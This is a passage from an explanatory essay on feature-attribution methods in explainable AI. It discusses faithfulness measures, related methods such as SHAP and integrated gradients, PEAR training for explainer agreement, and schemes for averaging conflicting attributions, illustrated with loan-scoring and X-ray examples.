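The bank would also have to estimate the 0.8 and the 0.3, which is hard without knowing what the model relied on. Measures of faithfulness can't simply replace that knowledge, because they can rank the same two explanations differently, as Shanklin and colleagues point out. For example, suppose the denial letter for the loan formula $4hu + 3m + 2.5r$ may give only one reason. *Sufficiency* measures how much of the score remains when the model sees only that reason. Missed payments alone give 3 of the 9.5 points and a short credit history alone gives 0, so missed payments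 rank higher. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the score falls without the reason. It falls by 3 without missed payments and by 4 without the short history, so the short history ranks higher. Agreement with an established method can't replace that knowledge either, because Neely and colleagues found that established methods also conflict with each other.

### Methods that share machinery

Many popular methods are closely related. Han and colleagues showed that SmoothGrad and the gradient differ only in how much they shift the input, that integrated gradients and gradient × input differ only in how far they scale it, and that LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all blank out features. Sarpong and Commey describe three more relationships.

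| Methods | How they are related |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP and exact Shapley values | They give the same scores once KernelSHAP has enough samples |
| DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | With one common DeepLIFT rule, their scores converge for small changes in the input |
| LRP and gradient × input | One version of LRP gives the same scores in ReLU networks without bias terms |

Agreement between closely related methods is still useful for checking for technical errors. If KernelSHAP matches exact Shapley values, for example, it used enough samples. But the match is almost no evidence that Shapley values describe the model well.

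Schuster and Boge suggest that LIME, SHAP and heatmaps are, at first sight, open to different errors. This is doubtful for LIME and KernelSHAP, because both may query the model on the same kind of unrealistic input, such as the 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history. If the model behaves strangely on such inputs, the explanations from both methods will be affected. Stegenga and Menon add that a shared assumption does no harm if it is well established. For example, all attribution methods can safely assume that the computer runs the model correctly. The assumption that blanking out a feature shows what the model would do without it is much more controversial.

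The choice of reference input can also make unrelated methods miss the same important feature. Suppose a bank's approval score is $3(1 - d) + q$, where $d$ is 1 if the applicant has heavy debts and $q$ is 1 if they have a steady income. An applicant with no debts and a steady income scores 4. With an all-zeros reference, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and gradient × input all give debt an attribution of 0, because the applicant's value for $d$ is the same as the reference value. But heavy debts would have lowered this applicant's score by 3 points, three times as much as losing the income. Only the plain gradient ranks debt first, with −3 for debt and 1 for income.

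The gradient is in some ways an ideal second method, since it is computed without altering the input and so avoids errors from unrealistic inputs. But it measures sensitivity to a small change, whereas SHAP divides up the output, so the two don't strictly have the same goal. Schuster and Boge's conditions are difficult to meet together because methods with the same goal tend to work in similar ways.

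### Agreement about reasons and correct predictions

The 95% in the calculation is only the probability that the model relied most on A, not that its prediction is right. For example, the earlier linear model predicted 30 instead of 3, even though SHAP and integrated gradients agreed exactly on the reasons for its prediction.

Suppose that in past cases the bank's model was right 92% of the time when it relied most on A and 88% when it didn't. Before we run any methods, a prediction has a 90% chance of being correct. If agreement on A is evidence only about whether the model relies most on A, then agreement among three independent methods raises that chance to just 91.8%.

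Agreement can also be evidence of a problem with the model. If A is the hospital's mark on an X-ray, each additional independent method that attributes the prediction to A strengthens the case that the network relies on a shortcut. Agreement is therefore reassuring only if there is also good reason to think the model should rely on A.

### Training a network so that methods agree

Some researchers treat disagreement as a problem to fix. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train networks to produce explanations that agree. They call their technique PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization). It adds a second term to the usual training loss, based on how well two attributions $a$ and $b$ of the same prediction correlate. The paper's printed formula adds the correlations to the loss, so minimizing it would reduce agreement. Since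 the aim is to increase agreement, the sign should be negative:

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\big[\mu\, s(a, b) + (1 - \mu)\, p(a, b)\big]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $s$ is the rank correlation, and $p$ is the correlation of the raw scores. $\lambda$ controls how much agreement counts, and $\mu$, usually 0.75, divides the weight between the two correlations. Exact ranks have no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation.

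The gradient and integrated gradients were chosen as the two methods because training requires attributions that the network's optimizer can differentiate. According to the paper, training the two to agree pushes the gradient at each input towards the average gradient along the path to that input. A network can easily achieve this by having the same gradient along the whole path, as a linear model does.

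The tests of PEAR used three tabular datasets, each with six or seven features and two classes. On California Housing, the gradient and integrated gradients ordered 87% of feature pairs the same way after ordinary training and 96% after PEAR training with $\lambda = 0.5$. Agreement also rose between methods outside the loss. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it went from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%.

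The table shows the networks' average test accuracy in percent, with a linear model for comparison.

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary training | PEAR, λ = 0.25 | PEAR, λ = 0.5 | PEAR, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable as long as the network still beats the linear model. All the networks in the table do, but on California Housing, PEAR with $\lambda = 0.5$ removed about half of the network's advantage over the linear model. A version trained only on the raw-score correlation fell to 80.3% accuracy, below the linear model. With the default settings, the networks whose explanations agreed more made about 88 more errors on the 5,159 test cases.

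The networks did become more linear. On flat slices through the input space, the contours of their outputs straightened as $\lambda$ rose, and a linear function fitted the outputs with a smaller average error. Schwarzschild and colleagues then tried weight decay, which penalizes large weights. It reduced the fitting error by a similar amount but hardly improved agreement, so they concluded that linearity alone is not enough to make the methods agree.

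That conclusion needs some care because the fitting error depends on the scale of the outputs. Weight decay tends to shrink outputs, and halving every output would halve the error without making the function any more linear. An exactly linear network would have the same gradient everywhere, so the two quantities that PEAR compares would match perfectly.

### Whether PEAR removes the fault or the warning

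Schwarzschild and colleagues defend training for agreement on practical grounds and don't claim that it makes a model easier to interpret. Developers already use these methods, and if the methods agree, it matters less which one a developer picks. PEAR also lets developers decide how much disagreement to accept instead of discovering it after training. Schwarzschild and colleagues also describe agreement as a sanity check, but the check is weaker when the network has been trained to pass it.

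They did test whether PEAR produces agreement by making the explanations meaningless. They added as many random features as there were real ones, retrained the networks, and counted how often at least one random feature appeared among an explanation's top five. With SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, PEAR reduced this from 43.1% of inputs to 0.1%. On California Housing, it rose for five of the six methods, mostly by a little, with the largest increase for SHAP, from 8.7% to 20.4%. If the features were ranked at random, this would happen on more than 98% of inputs, so the explanations clearly still contained information. But they didn't plant a fault in the networks, so the experiment can't show whether PEAR would remove one or hide it.

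PEAR's effect probably depends on whether the interactions a network has learned are real. If they aren't, making the network more linear could remove them. The Bank Marketing results fit this possibility, since accuracy stayed about the same up to $\lambda = 0.5$. If the interactions are real, as some of those in the housing data may be, PEAR makes the model worse.

A shortcut can survive the training. The earlier pneumonia network computes $4\min(m + b, 1) + c$, where $m$ and $b$ are two marks from the hospital and $c$ is a cloudy lung. For an image with all three, the gradient with respect to $m$, $b$ and $c$ is 0, 0 and 1, while the average gradient along the path is 2, 2 and 1. Their correlation is −1, the worst possible value under PEAR. The network could reach a correlation of 1 by computing $2m + 2b + c$. If the two marks always occur together in the training data, this change does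 not reduce accuracy, and the network still gets 4 of its 5 points from the shortcuts.

In this example, PEAR removes the warning without fixing the fault, but it also makes the fault easier to see. Leave-one-out gave the marks no credit before the change and now gives each of them 2, as every other method does. This helps a radiologist who reads the attributions, but a hospital that monitors only disagreement would no longer be warned.

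*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* conjectures that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if the model is already simple. If so, PEAR could make explanations more trustworthy by simplifying the model. The developer would then have to show that the simpler model is good enough for the task, since agreement between methods isn't evidence of that.

### Averaging conflicting attributions

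Averaging leaves the model alone and combines the explanations. This helps if the methods are noisy estimates of the same correct score. If their errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the average of $n$ methods has an error variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1 + (n - 1)\rho]}{n}$$

Averaging three methods with independent errors reduces the variance to a third of the original. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is still 87% of the original, so averaging closely related methods helps little. And if the methods measure different quantities, there is no single correct score to estimate. For the earlier applicant with three missed payments, the gradient correctly gives 0 and integrated gradients correctly gives 1, but their average of 0.5 is not the correct value of either quantity.

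*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) converts each method's scores to ranks and averages them, giving more weight to methods that agree with the others. This can increase the influence of methods that aren't independent. Suppose two nearly identical methods have an agreement score of 1 with each other and 0.2 with a third. The two similar methods then average 0.6 each and the third averages 0.2, so the third method's share of the weight falls from 33% under equal weighting to 14%. If the third method were the gradient in the debt example, the average would give little weight to the only method that ranked debt first.

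They tested the averages on eight datasets by using them to weight features in a nearest-neighbor model, which predicts from the most similar past cases. AGREE matched or beat a plain average of ranks on seven of the eight for explanations of single predictions, but was no better for explanations of whole models. Explanations score well on this test when they highlight features useful for predicting the label, so a faithful explanation of a bad model could score poorly.

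*Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* (Pirie, 2025) presents a later version that weights methods by stability instead of agreement. The weighted and plain averages were the most faithful options tested, and performed similarly when the methods were about equally stable. Pirie argues for reducing disagreement because conflicting explanations undermine trust and leave users unsure which to rely on. Pirie also warns that, with explanations that describe changes to a decision, a company could pick whichever one hides its bias. A fixed rule for combining explanations would make this harder.

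Averaging scores can also hide an important feature. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, give the example of three methods that score a feature $v$, $v$ and $-2v$. The mean is zero, although every method considers the feature relevant. The scores for a bankruptcy could similarly cancel out if one method counts it towards a loan denial and another counts it against. They instead average the features' ranks by absolute score, giving a feature less importance when the signs conflict but not dropping it. They combine DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP, which are unlikely to be fully independent because all three pass signals backwards through the network.

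Vascotto and colleagues argue that the combined attribution is a conservative explanation because an unstable or dissenting method can lower its stability and so flag an untrustworthy case. They altered each input slightly, measured how much the combined ranking changed, and checked whether three networks of different sizes predicted the same class. Among 500 home-equity credit applicants, the networks disagreed on 18% of those with stable rankings and 44% of those with unstable ones. On a dataset of dry beans, they disagreed on about 5% of the stable cases and 4% of the unstable ones. The AUROC for separating agreement from disagreement among the networks ranged from 0.48 to 0.73 across seven datasets.

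A warning can therefore remain after averaging, though this one comes from the stability of the combined ranking, not from conflict between methods. This warning may also add little to what the model's confidence already shows, and the study doesn't compare the two. Applicants near the cut-off could easily have both unstable rankings and networks that disagree.

*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, averages attributions from a nearest-neighbor model, a random forest and a neural network, using a different attribution method for each. Here the team uses the plain mean and counts it as an advantage that conflicting signs shrink a feature's score. When one model predicts the opposite class, they reverse the signs of its scores before averaging so that all three attributions refer to the same class. But a loan officer who saw only the average would not know that one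 of the three models had predicted the opposite class. Showing the three predictions and the spread of the scores beside the average would preserve that information with almost no extra work.
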